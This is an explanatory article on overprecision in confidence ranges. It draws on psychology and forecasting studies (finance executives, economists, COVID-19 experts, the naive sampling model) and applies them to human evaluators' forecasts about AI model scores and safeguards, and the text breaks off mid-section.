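# Overprecision in human evaluators' confidence about AI system behavior

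## What does it mean for a prediction's range to be too narrow?

Overprecision is excess certainty that an estimate is right. It usually shows up as ranges that miss the truth too often. For example, a person might be 90% sure that each of their ranges contains the right answer, but be wrong on far more than one question in ten. Psychologists treat overprecision as one of several kinds of overconfidence and have mostly studied it with quiz questions, such as the length of the Nile or the year of Mozart's birth.

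People who evaluate AI systems make similar judgements. A forecaster predicts what next year's models will score on a test. A red-teamer, who tests a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave, judges how hard a safeguard is to break. An auditor examines a system, or a developer's claims about it, and reports on its safety. Each has a best guess and some level of confidence in it, and a decision can depend as much on the confidence as on the guess.

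Suppose a developer is about to test a new model on a set of hazardous tasks, and treats a score of 80% or more as dangerous. Two forecasters, Ana and Ben, both expect the model to score 60%, but Ana's 90% range is 50 to 70 and Ben's is 35 to 85. If each belief follows a normal distribution, a 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side of the centre, so the standard deviation is about 6.1 points for Ana and 15.2 for Ben. The danger threshold is 20 points above their shared best guess, which is 3.3 standard deviations for Ana and 1.3 for Ben. The chance of a dangerous score is therefore about 0.05% under Ana's forecast and 9% under Ben's. A developer who trusts Ana might reasonably skip the extra safeguards, while one who trusts Ben probably shouldn't.

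Ana's 0.05% chance depends partly on assuming a bell curve. A 90% range doesn't specify how the other 10% of belief is distributed, and if Ana had put all of her upper 5% above the threshold, her chance would be 5%, which is still lower than Ben's. The problem also occurs outside AI. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) recounts how a US manufacturer asked its marketing staff for a range of likely sales and planned a new factory's capacity around the answer. The range was too narrow, and the factory could not meet the demand.

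### Three things called overconfidence

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) found that researchers had been using "overconfidence" for three different errors. Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one did: a student believes she got five quiz questions right when she got three. Overplacement is wrongly thinking that one did better than others: a student guesses that her score was the best in the class when half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure that one's estimate is right. If a hundred students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, and twenty of them scored above five, the group is overprecise. Moore and Healy describe the difference using the probabilities a person assigns to each possible answer: overestimation means that the average of this distribution is too high, while overprecision means that the distribution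 is too narrow.

In forecasts about an AI model, overestimation means judging the model's score, or any other quantity, to be higher than it is. If the model scores 45%, Ana and Ben have both overestimated it by 15 points, but only Ana's range excludes the true score. It would be overplacement if Ana wrongly believed she forecasts better than Ben.

Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision need not occur together. In Moore and Healy's experiment, 82 people each took 18 ten-question quizzes and gave a probability for every possible score, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. On the hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores by 0.79 points on average but underrated themselves relative to others by 1.36 points. On the easy quizzes, they underestimated their own scores by 0.22 points and overrated themselves relative to others by 0.48. Overprecision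 appeared at every level of difficulty. For each set of answers, Moore and Healy took the range of scores whose total probability was closest to 90%. People gave these ranges an average probability of 90.5%, but the ranges contained the actual score only 73.1% of the time.

A person can be too pessimistic and too sure at once. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* (Prims and Moore, 2017) describes someone who leaves an exam certain of having scored below 60% and come last, but who in fact scored 75% and placed around the class average. That person underestimated their score, underplaced themselves relative to the class, and was overprecise. A sceptic who is certain that a model will fail, and is wrong, could be in the same position. Calling someone "overconfident about AI" is therefore unclear unless the speaker specifies which error they mean.

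### Coverage and calibration

Ana and Ben gave credible intervals, which are ranges that a person believes contain the true value with a stated probability. Psychologists often call them subjective confidence intervals. Researchers usually get them by asking for them directly. McKenzie and colleagues had people write down a low and a high value for each of 40 quantities, so that they were 90% confident that the true value lay between the two, and told them to expect about four true values to fall outside their ranges.

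Coverage, or the hit rate, is the share of those ranges that did contain the true value. Calibration is the wider idea, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that things a person calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time. A well-calibrated person's 90% ranges have 90% coverage. (People's usual figure is nearer half.)

The example shows how quickly coverage falls as ranges narrow. Suppose Ben has the spread right, so that over many models the scores scatter around the best guess with a standard deviation of 15.2 points. Ana's ranges are then 40% as wide as they should be, and they would contain the score about 49% of the time, not the 90% she claims. Soll and Klayman (2004), in an earlier paper also called *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, found that people's ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as good calibration required.

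Coverage can also be low because a range is in the wrong place. Suppose Ana has the spread right, at 6.1 points, but the scores centre on 70 instead of 60. Her range of 50 to 70 now contains about half of the outcomes, so coverage is almost the same as before even though the width is right. The position of the misses distinguishes the two faults. They fall on both sides if the range is only too narrow, and mostly on one side if it is in the wrong place. *Forecast evaluation I* (Thorarinsdottir, 2021), a set of lecture slides on checking forecasts, treats forecasts that are too narrow, too wide and biased as separate faults, each with its own pattern of outcomes.

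Someone who is unsure where the centre of a range lies should make the range wider to allow for that. In *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which comes from variation in the world and remains even when the odds are known, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the judge doesn't know. A good range has to cover both. They asked 594 people to spread probabilities over quantities such as the commuting time of a randomly chosen worker in a given city, and told some of them the true median. Those people centred their answers better but did not make them narrower. Their average excess confidence was about 8 percentage points, compared with 11 for people who had to guess the median.

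If Ana's best guesses tend to be off by about 10 points, sometimes high and sometimes low, that error adds to the 6.1 points of ordinary scatter, and her 90% range should run from roughly 41 to 79. Failing to widen it is overprecision in the full sense. If her guesses are always 10 points too low, widening the range would raise her coverage, but moving its centre would be a better fix. A few surprises in the same direction aren't enough to show which problem she has.

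### Why not just give very wide ranges?

Anyone can reach perfect coverage on a percentage score by answering "0 to 100" every time. A useful measure therefore has to charge for width as well as for misses, and the interval score does this. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, give it in a form where lower is better:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the range)

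Here l and u are the lower and upper ends of the range, and α is the probability left outside it, which is 0.1 for a 90% range. The distance is zero when the range contains the outcome. With α = 0.1 the multiplier is 20, so each point by which the outcome falls outside the range adds the same penalty as 20 points of width.

If the model scores 82, Ana's range misses by 12 points and her score is 20 + 20 × 12 = 260. Ben's range contains the outcome, so his score is just its width, 50. If the model scores 62, both ranges contain it, and Ana's score of 20 is better than Ben's 50. She does better than Ben for any outcome between 48.5 and 71.5. The table also includes a forecaster who always answers 0 to 100, and gives the average score each range would get over many outcomes centred on 60.

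| 90% range | Outcome 62 | Outcome 82 | Average if the true standard deviation is 6.1 | Average if it is 15.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 50–70 | 20 | 260 | 25 | 113 |
| Ben, 35–85 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 63 |
| 0–100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The forecaster whose spread is right gets the better average score because of the multiplier on misses. Raising the top of a range by one point adds one point to the penalty for width, but removes 20 points of penalty whenever the outcome lies above the new top. This improves the expected score as long as the chance of such an outcome exceeds 1 in 20, so the best place for the top is where exactly 5% of the forecaster's belief lies above it. By the same reasoning, the best place for the bottom is where 5% lies below it. Forecasters therefore get their best expected score by reporting an honest 90% range, and widening or narrowing that range makes the expected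 score worse.

Padding a range also makes it less useful to the person relying on it. McKenzie and colleagues compare two estimates of a house's selling price, $480,000 to $520,000 and $200,000 to $800,000. If the house sells for $525,000, only the wide range contains the price, yet they suspect that many people would still prefer the narrow one. The narrow range also has the better interval score, on which lower is better. Treating both as 90% ranges and measuring in thousands of dollars, it scores 140 and the wide one 600. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *the case for overconfidence is overstated*, gives the everyday example of a dinner guest who promises to arrive "between 5 and 8". The fair reply there is that nobody needs to talk in 90% ranges at home, but a person who has been asked for one should give one.

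A forecast can have correct coverage and still be unhelpful. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, distinguish calibration, which depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes, from sharpness, which depends only on how concentrated the forecasts are. They recommend the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated. One of their simulated forecasters ignores all current information and always predicts the long-run spread of outcomes, which gives it correct coverage. The AI equivalent would be to give every new model the range that held 90% of past models' scores. That range might be well calibrated over a long run of similar models, but it wouldn't help identify which one is dangerous.

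Ranges are sometimes too wide. Bracher and colleagues checked two statistical models that forecast US influenza a week ahead in the 2016/2017 season, and found that the models' 80% ranges contained 88% and 100% of the outcomes.

### How much a miss can show

A calibrated person's 90% ranges should miss one time in ten, so Ana could be calibrated even though her range misses the model's score of 82. According to Thorarinsdottir's slides, nobody can assess calibration from one forecast and one outcome. One hit doesn't show that a forecaster is calibrated either, since 90% ranges that are too narrow could still contain the outcome half the time.

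Evidence that a forecaster's ranges are too narrow builds slowly as outcomes accumulate. Over ten independent questions, a forecaster with perfectly calibrated 90% ranges will miss three or more times about 7% of the time, so seven hits out of ten is weak evidence that the ranges are too narrow. That forecaster would get five or fewer hits less than 0.2% of the time, so such a result is hard to attribute to luck. *Learning to forecast* (2022), a report on a forecasting challenge that covered the German stock index, temperature and wind, based each coverage figure on 13 or 14 weeks of outcomes and therefore interpreted the figures only broadly. With 13 outcomes, a single one moves coverage by nearly 8 percentage points.

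Those calculations need the outcomes to be independent, and this requirement is the easiest to get wrong with AI forecasts. Suppose a hundred people give 90% ranges for one model's score, most of them centred near 60. The model scores 82 and eighty of the ranges miss. These misses are weaker evidence of overprecision than they appear, because they all happened for the same reason, that the model did better than almost everybody expected. Had it scored 62, the same ranges would have had coverage close to 100%. If the hits and misses of n ranges all correlate with one another at ρ, they carry about as much information on coverage as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ranges. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred ranges carry about as much information as two independent ones.

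Asking more questions helps less when a single cause can affect many of the answers. *ForecastBench* (2024), which scores AI systems on forecasting questions, treats its questions as independent in its statistical tests. It notes that this could overstate certainty if accuracy is correlated within a topic, though the effect is probably small there because its sources are so varied. The risk is greater for a set of questions about AI benchmarks that all resolve in the same year, because one jump in capability could push every result outside its predicted range.

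We can sometimes tell that some of a group's ranges are wrong before the outcome is known. If half the group predicts 50 to 70 and the other half predicts 75 to 95, at least half of them will miss. One such case doesn't establish that their ranges are too narrow, because calibrated people with different information will occasionally disagree that sharply on a single question.

### Confidence in a yes-or-no answer

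Evaluators often give a single answer about AI with a confidence attached, such as being 91% sure that the model will stay below the threshold. Ben would give this answer, and so would Carla, a third forecaster, whose 90% range is 62 to 82. Her centre is 12 points higher than his, but her range is less than half as wide, so they arrive at the same probability for this threshold. Now suppose that answers of this kind, given with 91% confidence, prove right only 75% of the time. The forecasters are badly calibrated, but we can't tell from their answers whether they expected too little of the models or made their ranges too narrow around a reasonable estimate.

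Psychology studies that use quiz questions have a version of the same problem, because they often can't separate overestimating one's performance from trusting one's knowledge too much, which is overprecision. Moore and Healy count this among the field's main problems. About 74% of the studies of overestimation that they reviewed asked people for their confidence in individual answers. In one classic example, people answer whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, then state how likely they are to be right, from 50% to 100%. Someone who is too sure of their answer makes both errors, and this format can't distinguish them. To separate the two, people would have to be able to be too sure that they had answered wrong. That makes no sense with two options, because a person who is sure that "precious stone" is wrong would answer "liqueur". Prims and Moore say that such questions "perfectly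 confound" the two errors.

The format remains common. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) measured overconfidence in eleven AI models from 2024 and 2025 by subtracting their average accuracy (79%) from their average confidence (88%). That is a sound measure of calibration, but for most of the paper's question sets it blends the two errors. One set that separates them better asked the models to guess a person's age at death and to state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. The six models not marketed as reasoning models guessed nearly as well as life tables allow. Their guesses had a 53% chance of being close enough, out of a possible 57%, but their average confidence was 66.5%. Badly placed guesses can explain little of that gap, so most of it looks like overprecision.

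Moore and Healy separated overprecision from overestimation by asking people to give a probability for each possible total score on a set of questions. A person can then be found too sure of having done badly. The same method works for predictions about AI. An evaluator's 90% range for how many of twenty tasks a model will fail can have the wrong centre, the wrong width, or both. Comparing several such ranges with the results, each on a separate set of tasks, can show which.

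## How often do people's ranges miss, and do experts do better?

*A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1982), by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa of Harvard University, reports one of the best-known early tests of people's ranges. It covers how well untrained people can express uncertainty about almanac quantities, which most people don't know but anyone can look up. Moore and Healy cite it and two later studies as evidence that 90% ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. The figure varies by study, and McKenzie and colleagues say it is typically between 30% and 60%. They describe attempts to improve it, including Alpert and Raiffa's training, as only modestly successful.

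People seem to be partly aware that their ranges are too narrow. When researchers ask them how many of their ranges contained the truth, they usually give a number between the confidence level they stated and the share that actually did. For example, someone whose 90% ranges contain the answer 45% of the time might guess 65%.

People might do better on a subject they follow for a living than on trivia such as the gestation period of an Asian elephant. Several groups of professionals have given ranges or probabilities that researchers could later check.

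### Finance chiefs and the stock market

Every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011, Duke University asked US finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, to predict the coming year's return on the S&P 500 stock index. Each gave a low figure that they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding, so about 80% of the ranges should have contained the actual return. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) checked more than 13,300 of these ranges and found that only 36.3% did.

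The return was below the executives' range in 30.5% of cases and above it in 33.2%, which suggests that the ranges missed mainly because they were too narrow. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, about a third of the 42.2 points spanned by the middle 80% of one-year returns between 1950 and 2011. If returns followed a bell curve, 80% ranges that narrow would contain about 34% of outcomes even if they were centred correctly, which is close to the actual 36.3%.

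The finance chiefs' best guesses had no significant relation to the returns that followed, which is evidence against the defense that their ranges were narrow because they knew more about next year than the historical record shows. Ben-David and colleagues also checked whether the executives were just bad at estimating numbers, by asking them to work out without a calculator how many years it would take $1 to reach $1 million if it doubled annually. Just over half of the answers were within a year of the correct figure, 20, and executives who did worse on this question didn't give narrower ranges.

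Coverage was lowest when the market was hardest to predict. The ranges contained 23% of outcomes in quarters when an index of expected volatility was above its median, compared with 51% in the other quarters. The executives lowered the bottom of their ranges in turbulent times, but not enough. During the calm period from June 2003 to November 2006, coverage rose to 59%, and nearly all of the misses were returns above the range, so the ranges were too low as well as too narrow.

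This evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because hundreds of executives predicted the same return each quarter and the one-year periods overlapped. Ben-David and colleagues allowed for the overlap and calculated a standard error of 7.8 percentage points, roughly what 38 independent ranges would give. Coverage was still more than five standard errors below 80%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Selection is harder to rule out completely, since usually only 5% to 8% of the people invited replied, but the researchers found no sign that executives with narrow ranges were more likely to reply. They also cite a study of Japanese chief executives by Inoue, Kato and Yamasaki, which found the same coverage, 36.3%, for 80% ranges.

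The executives did somewhat better when they predicted the average annual return over ten years. Their 80% ranges averaged 9.4 points wide, about three-quarters of the historical spread of 12.4 points. This compares only widths, because most of those ten-year periods had not yet ended.

### Economists and the horizon of a forecast

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters asks economists for probabilities instead of a range. It divides the possible values of a quantity such as economic growth into bins, say 1% to 2% and 2% to 3%, and each economist spreads 100% probability across them. *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* examined 16,559 of these forecasts and found, according to the Irish Times, that the economists were on average 53% confident that they had picked the right bin but were right only 23% of the time. When they were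 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time.

Some economists guessed too high and others too low, so shared optimism or pessimism can't explain the gap. More experienced economists picked the right bin more often, but their greater confidence offset the gain in accuracy.

Those averages combine forecasts made a few months ahead with others made up to two years ahead. Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed separated them in Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), using the same survey's forecasts of output growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022. For each forecast, Del Negro divided the squared error by the variance that the economist's probabilities implied:

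ratio = (outcome − mean forecast)² / stated variance

If economists state their uncertainty correctly, this ratio should average one. For forecasts one to two years ahead, it averaged between two and four, so their errors were typically 1.4 to 2 times as large as their stated uncertainty implied. For forecasts less than a year ahead, it averaged below one, so they were slightly less certain than they should have been.

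The long-horizon result is less secure than the short summary suggests. The standard errors are large, and the inflation data never rule out a ratio of one. *A Bayesian Approach for Inference on Probabilistic Surveys* (Bassetti, Casarin and Del Negro, 2022), the technical paper behind the post, also shows that the result depends heavily on how researchers interpret the answers. Many economists give round numbers and assign zero probability to bins they presumably consider unlikely but not impossible. Bassetti and colleagues treat those answers as approximations. A common alternative, fitting a standard curve to each economist's answers and taking the zeros literally, makes the economists look about twice as overprecise at long horizons. The comparison of 53% confidence with 23% accuracy may therefore overstate how sure the economists were.

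Bassetti and colleagues also tested whether economists who express more uncertainty make larger errors. For forecasts of output growth nearly two years ahead, they found no relationship, either between economists or over time, so a reader would have no reason to trust a forecast with a narrow spread more than one with a wide spread. At short horizons, errors rose almost in proportion to stated uncertainty.

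Economists aren't always cautious at short horizons. Huang and colleagues studied a similar European Central Bank survey about the eurozone and found that economists were too certain about growth, inflation and unemployment at both short and long horizons.

### Comparing the professions

McKenzie and colleagues describe several smaller studies of professionals. Russo and Schoemaker asked people in advertising, petroleum and money management about their own fields. These professionals' 90% and 95% ranges typically contained the correct answer 40% to 60% of the time. Önkal and colleagues compared professional currency forecasters with well-informed amateurs. The professionals made better point predictions, but both groups' 90% ranges for exchange rates a day or a week ahead contained the outcome only 40% to 56% of the time.

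Financial auditors did much better. Tomassini and colleagues asked them to give ranges for account balances in financial statements, and their 98% ranges contained the true figure 93% of the time. Their 50% and 80% ranges were, if anything, too wide. But the auditors received detailed training in stating probabilities, gave several points on a distribution instead of a single range, and could revise their answers. The study also had no comparison group of novices, so we can't tell whether knowledge of auditing made the difference.

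These figures are hard to compare directly because the studies used different stated probabilities. A rough way to compare them is to estimate how many times wider the ranges would need to be to contain the true value as often as stated, assuming errors follow a bell curve centred on the best guess.

| Who was estimating | Stated probability | Actual coverage | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|---|
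| People answering quiz questions | 90% | 30–60% | 2.0–4.3 times |
| Finance chiefs, stock market | 80% | 36% | 2.7 times |
| Economists, chosen bin | 53% | 23% | 2.5 times |
| Currency forecasters | 90% | 40–56% | 2.1–3.1 times |
| Financial auditors, account balances | 98% | 93% | 1.3 times |

By this measure, finance chiefs and economists look about as overprecise as people answering quiz questions. The calculation treats every miss as the result of a range that is too narrow, so it overstates the widening needed when the best guesses are systematically biased. Del Negro's result for economists forecasting one to two years ahead is based on the size of errors rather than the number of misses, and it implies a smaller widening of 1.4 to 2 times.

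### Why knowing more may not improve coverage

Professionals' coverage could be poor but still better than other people's. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues gave the same 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals. Half of the questions were about the university and half were about the technology industry, so each group was expert on one subject and novice on the other. This design keeps differences in age or education between the groups from being mistaken for an effect of knowledge.

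On questions with percentage answers, such as the share of students who came from San Diego, experts' 90% ranges contained the true answer 44% of the time and novices' did 41% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance. But the experts' ranges were better in that they were narrower and their midpoints were closer to the truth. The closer midpoints made the ranges more likely to contain the true answer, but the narrower widths roughly cancelled out that gain.

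Coverage depends on the width of the range relative to the size of the error, so learning more about a subject improves coverage only if ranges shrink proportionally less than errors do. Suppose a novice's midpoints scatter around the truth in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each range extends 11 points to either side. About 42% of those ranges would contain the truth. An expert whose midpoints have a standard deviation of 10 points would reach 73% with ranges of the same width, but only 42% with ranges half as wide.

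The expert's narrower ranges are still more useful. Their average interval score (lower is better) is half the novice's, because their width and average miss are both half as large. A client who wants a good estimate should ask the expert, but shouldn't assume that the expert's 90% ranges will contain the answer nine times out of ten.

Many people do seem to make that assumption. McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to predict the results for the percentage questions. The students expected experts' ranges to have about 75% coverage and novices' to have 48%, which was nearly right for novices but far too high for experts. They correctly expected the experts' ranges to be narrower and better centred.

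The results differed a little for questions about quantities, such as a company's revenue, where experts had 43% coverage and novices 36%. Most of the difference came from students answering questions about the technology industry, where the true values averaged more than 27 billion. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the students struggled to make their ranges wide enough for such large numbers. Knowledge can also make calibration worse. In Yates and colleagues' study of stock-price predictions, graduate finance students were more overconfident than undergraduates.

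Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, experts' ranges missed less often than the public's. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 UK experts and 2,086 members of the public for 75% ranges on four quantities, including deaths and infections by the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). The experts were epidemiologists, statisticians, clinicians and others in related fields. Depending on the question, 36% to 57% of the experts' ranges contained the outcome, compared with 8% to 20% of the public's. Among the most numerate quarter of the public, the figures were still only 10% to 27%.

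The public's best guesses were often so far from the answer that only a very wide range could have contained it. Their median prediction for UK infections was 250,000, while the experts' was 4 million and the researchers' later estimate of the true number was about 6.4 million. The experts also underestimated deaths, with a median prediction of 30,000 against an actual 75,346. Their low coverage therefore reflects ranges that were in the wrong place as well as too narrow. Some members of the public also found the instructions hard to follow, and all four questions concerned the same pandemic, so the size of the experts' advantage might be different for other subjects.

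Two other pandemic studies combined people's forecasts. In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, a crowd's combined 90% ranges for cases two weeks ahead contained 69% of outcomes. The self-declared experts' combined forecasts scored slightly worse than the whole crowd's. In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, the combined 90% ranges for US deaths in 2020 from all five surveys contained the eventual total of 336,802. But all five ranges predicted the same number, and some were very wide, with upper ends as high as 1.7 million.

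### Measuring certainty without asking for a range

A weakness of most of these studies is that people rarely state 90% ranges outside surveys and laboratories, and someone might be bad at producing them without being too sure of anything. Mannes and Moore (2013), in *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, avoided this problem by inferring people's certainty from how they adjusted a single estimate when errors in one direction carried a larger penalty.

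People make this kind of adjustment when they travel to an important meeting. Arriving late is worse than arriving early, so they allow extra time, and they should allow more when they are less sure how long the journey will take. Suppose each minute late is nine times as bad as each minute early. They should then allow enough time for a 90% chance of arriving on time. If journey times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, that means allowing about 13 minutes more than the average journey time. A traveller who adds only 5 minutes is acting as if the standard deviation were about 4 minutes.

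The Association for Psychological Science describes three studies by Mannes and Moore in *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors*. Participants guessed the local high temperature on randomly chosen days to win lottery tickets. In some rounds, close guesses won whether they were too high or too low. In others, only correct guesses and overestimates won, or only correct guesses and underestimates. People shifted their guesses in the profitable direction, but by less than they should have given how accurate their guesses were, as if they knew the temperatures better than they did.

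People might also adjust too little because they misunderstand the payoffs or are reluctant to give a number they don't believe. But certainty appears to be part of the explanation, because participants who felt more confident moved their guesses less. When the researchers told participants that their errors were 2.5 times as large as they really were, the overprecision disappeared.

This result makes it harder to dismiss overprecision as a quirk of asking for ranges, but different methods may not identify the same people as overprecise. Li (2024) found that, across tasks that included baseball forecasts and guesses of people's weight, different measures of precision correlated less than they would if they all measured the same thing.

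### Horizon, feedback and difficulty

Some of the conditions in these studies also occur in AI evaluation, including long forecasting horizons. A prediction of what AI models will be able to do in two years is closer to the economists' long-range forecasts than to their next-quarter forecasts. But the length of the horizon isn't the only factor. The UK crowd's ranges for COVID-19 cases just two weeks ahead were too narrow, and the finance chiefs' coverage was worst in volatile markets. A forecast about next month's model could be similarly difficult if capabilities are changing quickly.

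AI evaluation tasks also vary in how quickly and clearly they provide feedback. Prims and Moore note that extensive practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback can reduce overconfidence, citing studies of bridge players and weather forecasters. Someone who predicts a benchmark score can get such feedback as soon as the test runs. Someone who judges that a safeguard will hold may wait much longer, and if nobody reports breaking it, that could mean the safeguard works or that no capable attacker has tried.

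Even clear feedback may not correct people's ranges if it arrives slowly. Chief financial officers can check their one-year forecasts against a published index. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) followed executives who made several of these forecasts over 12 years. According to a passage quoted by Benefits Canada, those whose range missed the outcome widened their next one by about 7.5 percentage points on average, but would have had to widen it by another 23.1 points to be well calibrated. Even the executives with the longest track records weren't well calibrated.

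Moore and Healy's quizzes produced overprecision on both easy and hard questions, so an evaluator can't assume a narrow range is safe because the task is easy. The type of quantity may matter more than difficulty. A benchmark score has to lie between 0% and 100%, but the number of attempts needed to break a safeguard could be ten or ten million. Predicting that number is more like answering the technology-industry questions with answers in the billions, where the students' ranges missed especially often.

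## Why are people's ranges too narrow?

Psychologists have proposed four main reasons why people's ranges so often miss the true value. People may overlook ways they could be wrong, assume the few cases they remember are representative, fail to widen a range to account for what they don't know, or give a narrow answer because a wide one seems useless. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same person. Some critics add that researchers ask for ranges in an unnatural way, so people's real beliefs are less overprecise than their answers.

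### Overlooked ways of being wrong

Moore (2022) argues in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems* that people are too sure because they neglect ways they could be wrong. There may be too many for them to think of, and they give the probability of the neglected ones to their favoured answer.

Suppose six things could each push a model's score outside Ana's range of 50 to 70. The testers might give the model better tools, for example, or let it work for longer. If each has an independent 5% chance of pushing the score out, the range has about a 74% chance of containing the score (0.95⁶). If Ana has thought of only two of them, she will put that chance at about 90% (0.95²). Her excess confidence comes entirely from the four she missed, since she judged the other two correctly.

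Moore argues that this explains why the format of a question affects overprecision so much. An experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen, described in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, fits the idea. One group gave both ends of a range, a second gave only the lower end, and a third gave only the upper end. Combining the separate ends produced a wider range than the first group gave, perhaps because people who think about one end at a time recall more varied evidence.

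The theory is hard to test, though, unless researchers can measure which possibilities people considered. Anyone whose ranges miss too often has in some sense neglected ways of being wrong, so the misses alone can't confirm the theory. Listing the possible outcomes also doesn't eliminate overprecision. Soll and colleagues' participants put a probability on every possible answer, so they hadn't overlooked any, but they were still about 10 percentage points too confident on average.

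### Mistaking a few cases for the whole picture

*The naïve intuitive statistician* (Juslin, Winman and Hansson, 2007) sets out the naive sampling model, in which a person recalls a small sample of similar cases and describes it accurately. The person's mistake is to assume that other cases resemble the sample.

Suppose a forecaster remembers how five comparable models scored on a test: 48%, 55%, 61%, 66% and 70%. All five lie between 48 and 70, so the forecaster gives that as a range and feels nearly certain of it. But small samples tend to leave out the extremes. Five scores divide the scale into six gaps, including the one below the lowest score and the one above the highest. Over many such samples, the next model's score is equally likely to land in any of the six, and two of them are outside the range. The range therefore contains the next score only four times in six, or 67% of the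 time. The general formula for n remembered cases is:

coverage = (n − 1) / (n + 1)

Coverage falls to 60% with four cases and 50% with three, which is about what studies of 90% ranges find. If the scores follow a bell curve, ranges based on five cases are on average 71% as wide as a correct 90% range. The narrower width alone would reduce coverage to about 76%. Coverage falls further because the centre and spread vary from sample to sample, and some are far from the true values.

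The same memories are a better guide when someone else proposes the range. Suppose the proposed range is 50 to 70. The forecaster can estimate how likely it is to contain the next score by counting how many remembered scores fall inside it. If those scores are a random sample, the share inside a preset range will, on average, equal the true probability. This could explain why, as Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003) describe in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, people often judge probabilities fairly realistically but become extremely overconfident when they have to produce a range themselves.

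Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) found more direct evidence in four experiments on how people guess single values. Participants sometimes guessed values that, when probed, they knew to be the least likely. This can easily happen when people draw a few cases from memory, but it would be strange if they were consulting a stored picture of the whole distribution. In computer modelling, small samples limited by short-term memory predicted the answers better than a stored picture based on a large sample. Participants also used a shortcut based on recognition, which the naive sampling model hadn't predicted.

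Limited short-term memory might also help explain why experts' ranges don't contain the answer more often than novices' do. Experts know more relevant cases, but may not be able to hold more of them in mind at once. Their ranges would then be narrower and centred closer to the answer, but would contain it about as often. McKenzie and colleagues found this pattern for questions with percentage answers.

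### Knowing one's ignorance without allowing for it

A person's range can be too narrow because they think the world varies less than it does, or because they don't allow for being wrong about it. Coverage can't separate these errors, so Soll and colleagues borrowed a method that economists use to measure wealth inequality.

The researchers illustrate this with a hypothetical judge who predicts the finishing time of a random runner in the 2016 Boston Marathon by giving a probability for each of five bins. They sort the bins from most to least likely in the judge's opinion and add up the probabilities bin by bin, then do the same with the actual share of runners in those bins.

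| Bins included so far, in the judge's order | Judge's total | Actual total | Excess confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5:00–5:59 | 38.0% | 7.8% | 30.2 points |
| and 4:00–4:59 | 63.0% | 36.5% | 26.5 points |
| and 6:00 or more | 83.0% | 36.9% | 46.1 points |
| and 3:00–3:59 | 95.0% | 94.5% | 0.5 points |
| and under 3:00 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

On average over the first four rows, the judge is 25.8 points too confident. A graph of the running total is a Lorenz curve, and a number called the Gini coefficient summarises it:

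G = N/(N − 1) × (2A − 1)

Here N is the number of bins and A is the area under the curve. G is 0 if every bin gets the same probability and 1 if a single bin gets all of it. The judge's G is 0.395. The distribution of actual finishing times, with its bins sorted from most to least common, has a G of 0.689, because 57.6% of the runners finished between three and four hours. The judge therefore overestimates how much finishing times vary.

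A third coefficient uses the actual shares but keeps the judge's order, so it measures how much confidence the judge's ranking deserved. Its value is −0.121, which is negative because the bins the judge ranked as most likely contained few runners. Half the difference between 0.395 and −0.121 is 0.258, the average excess confidence from the table. So a judge can spread probability more widely than the real outcomes and still be overprecise, if most of that probability is in the wrong bins.

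In the first experiment, which compared people who knew the true median with people who didn't, the average G was 0.435 for people's answers and 0.404 for the real distributions. People were roughly right about how much the world varies, although they made incomes look too similar and temperatures too variable. But their rankings of the bins justified a G of only 0.238. They gave roughly their best guess at the real distribution, without widening it to allow for the guess being wrong.

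Perhaps people hadn't thought about how much they didn't know. To make this obvious to them, some of the 672 participants in the second experiment were told which bin was the most common for three questions, then answered the next three without this help. Other participants received the help only in the second half, throughout or not at all. Losing the help had no measurable effect on how widely people spread their probabilities. In the second half, people without the help were about 11 points too confident on average, compared with 7 for people who had it.

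The third experiment, with 960 people who had passed a short maths test, shows more clearly what goes wrong. Each question divided a quantity, such as commuting times in Atlanta, into five categories. One group estimated the share of people in the most common category, whichever that was. The other group chose the category they thought was most common, then estimated the chance that a random person would be in it. The second group's estimates should be lower if they have any doubt about which category is most common.

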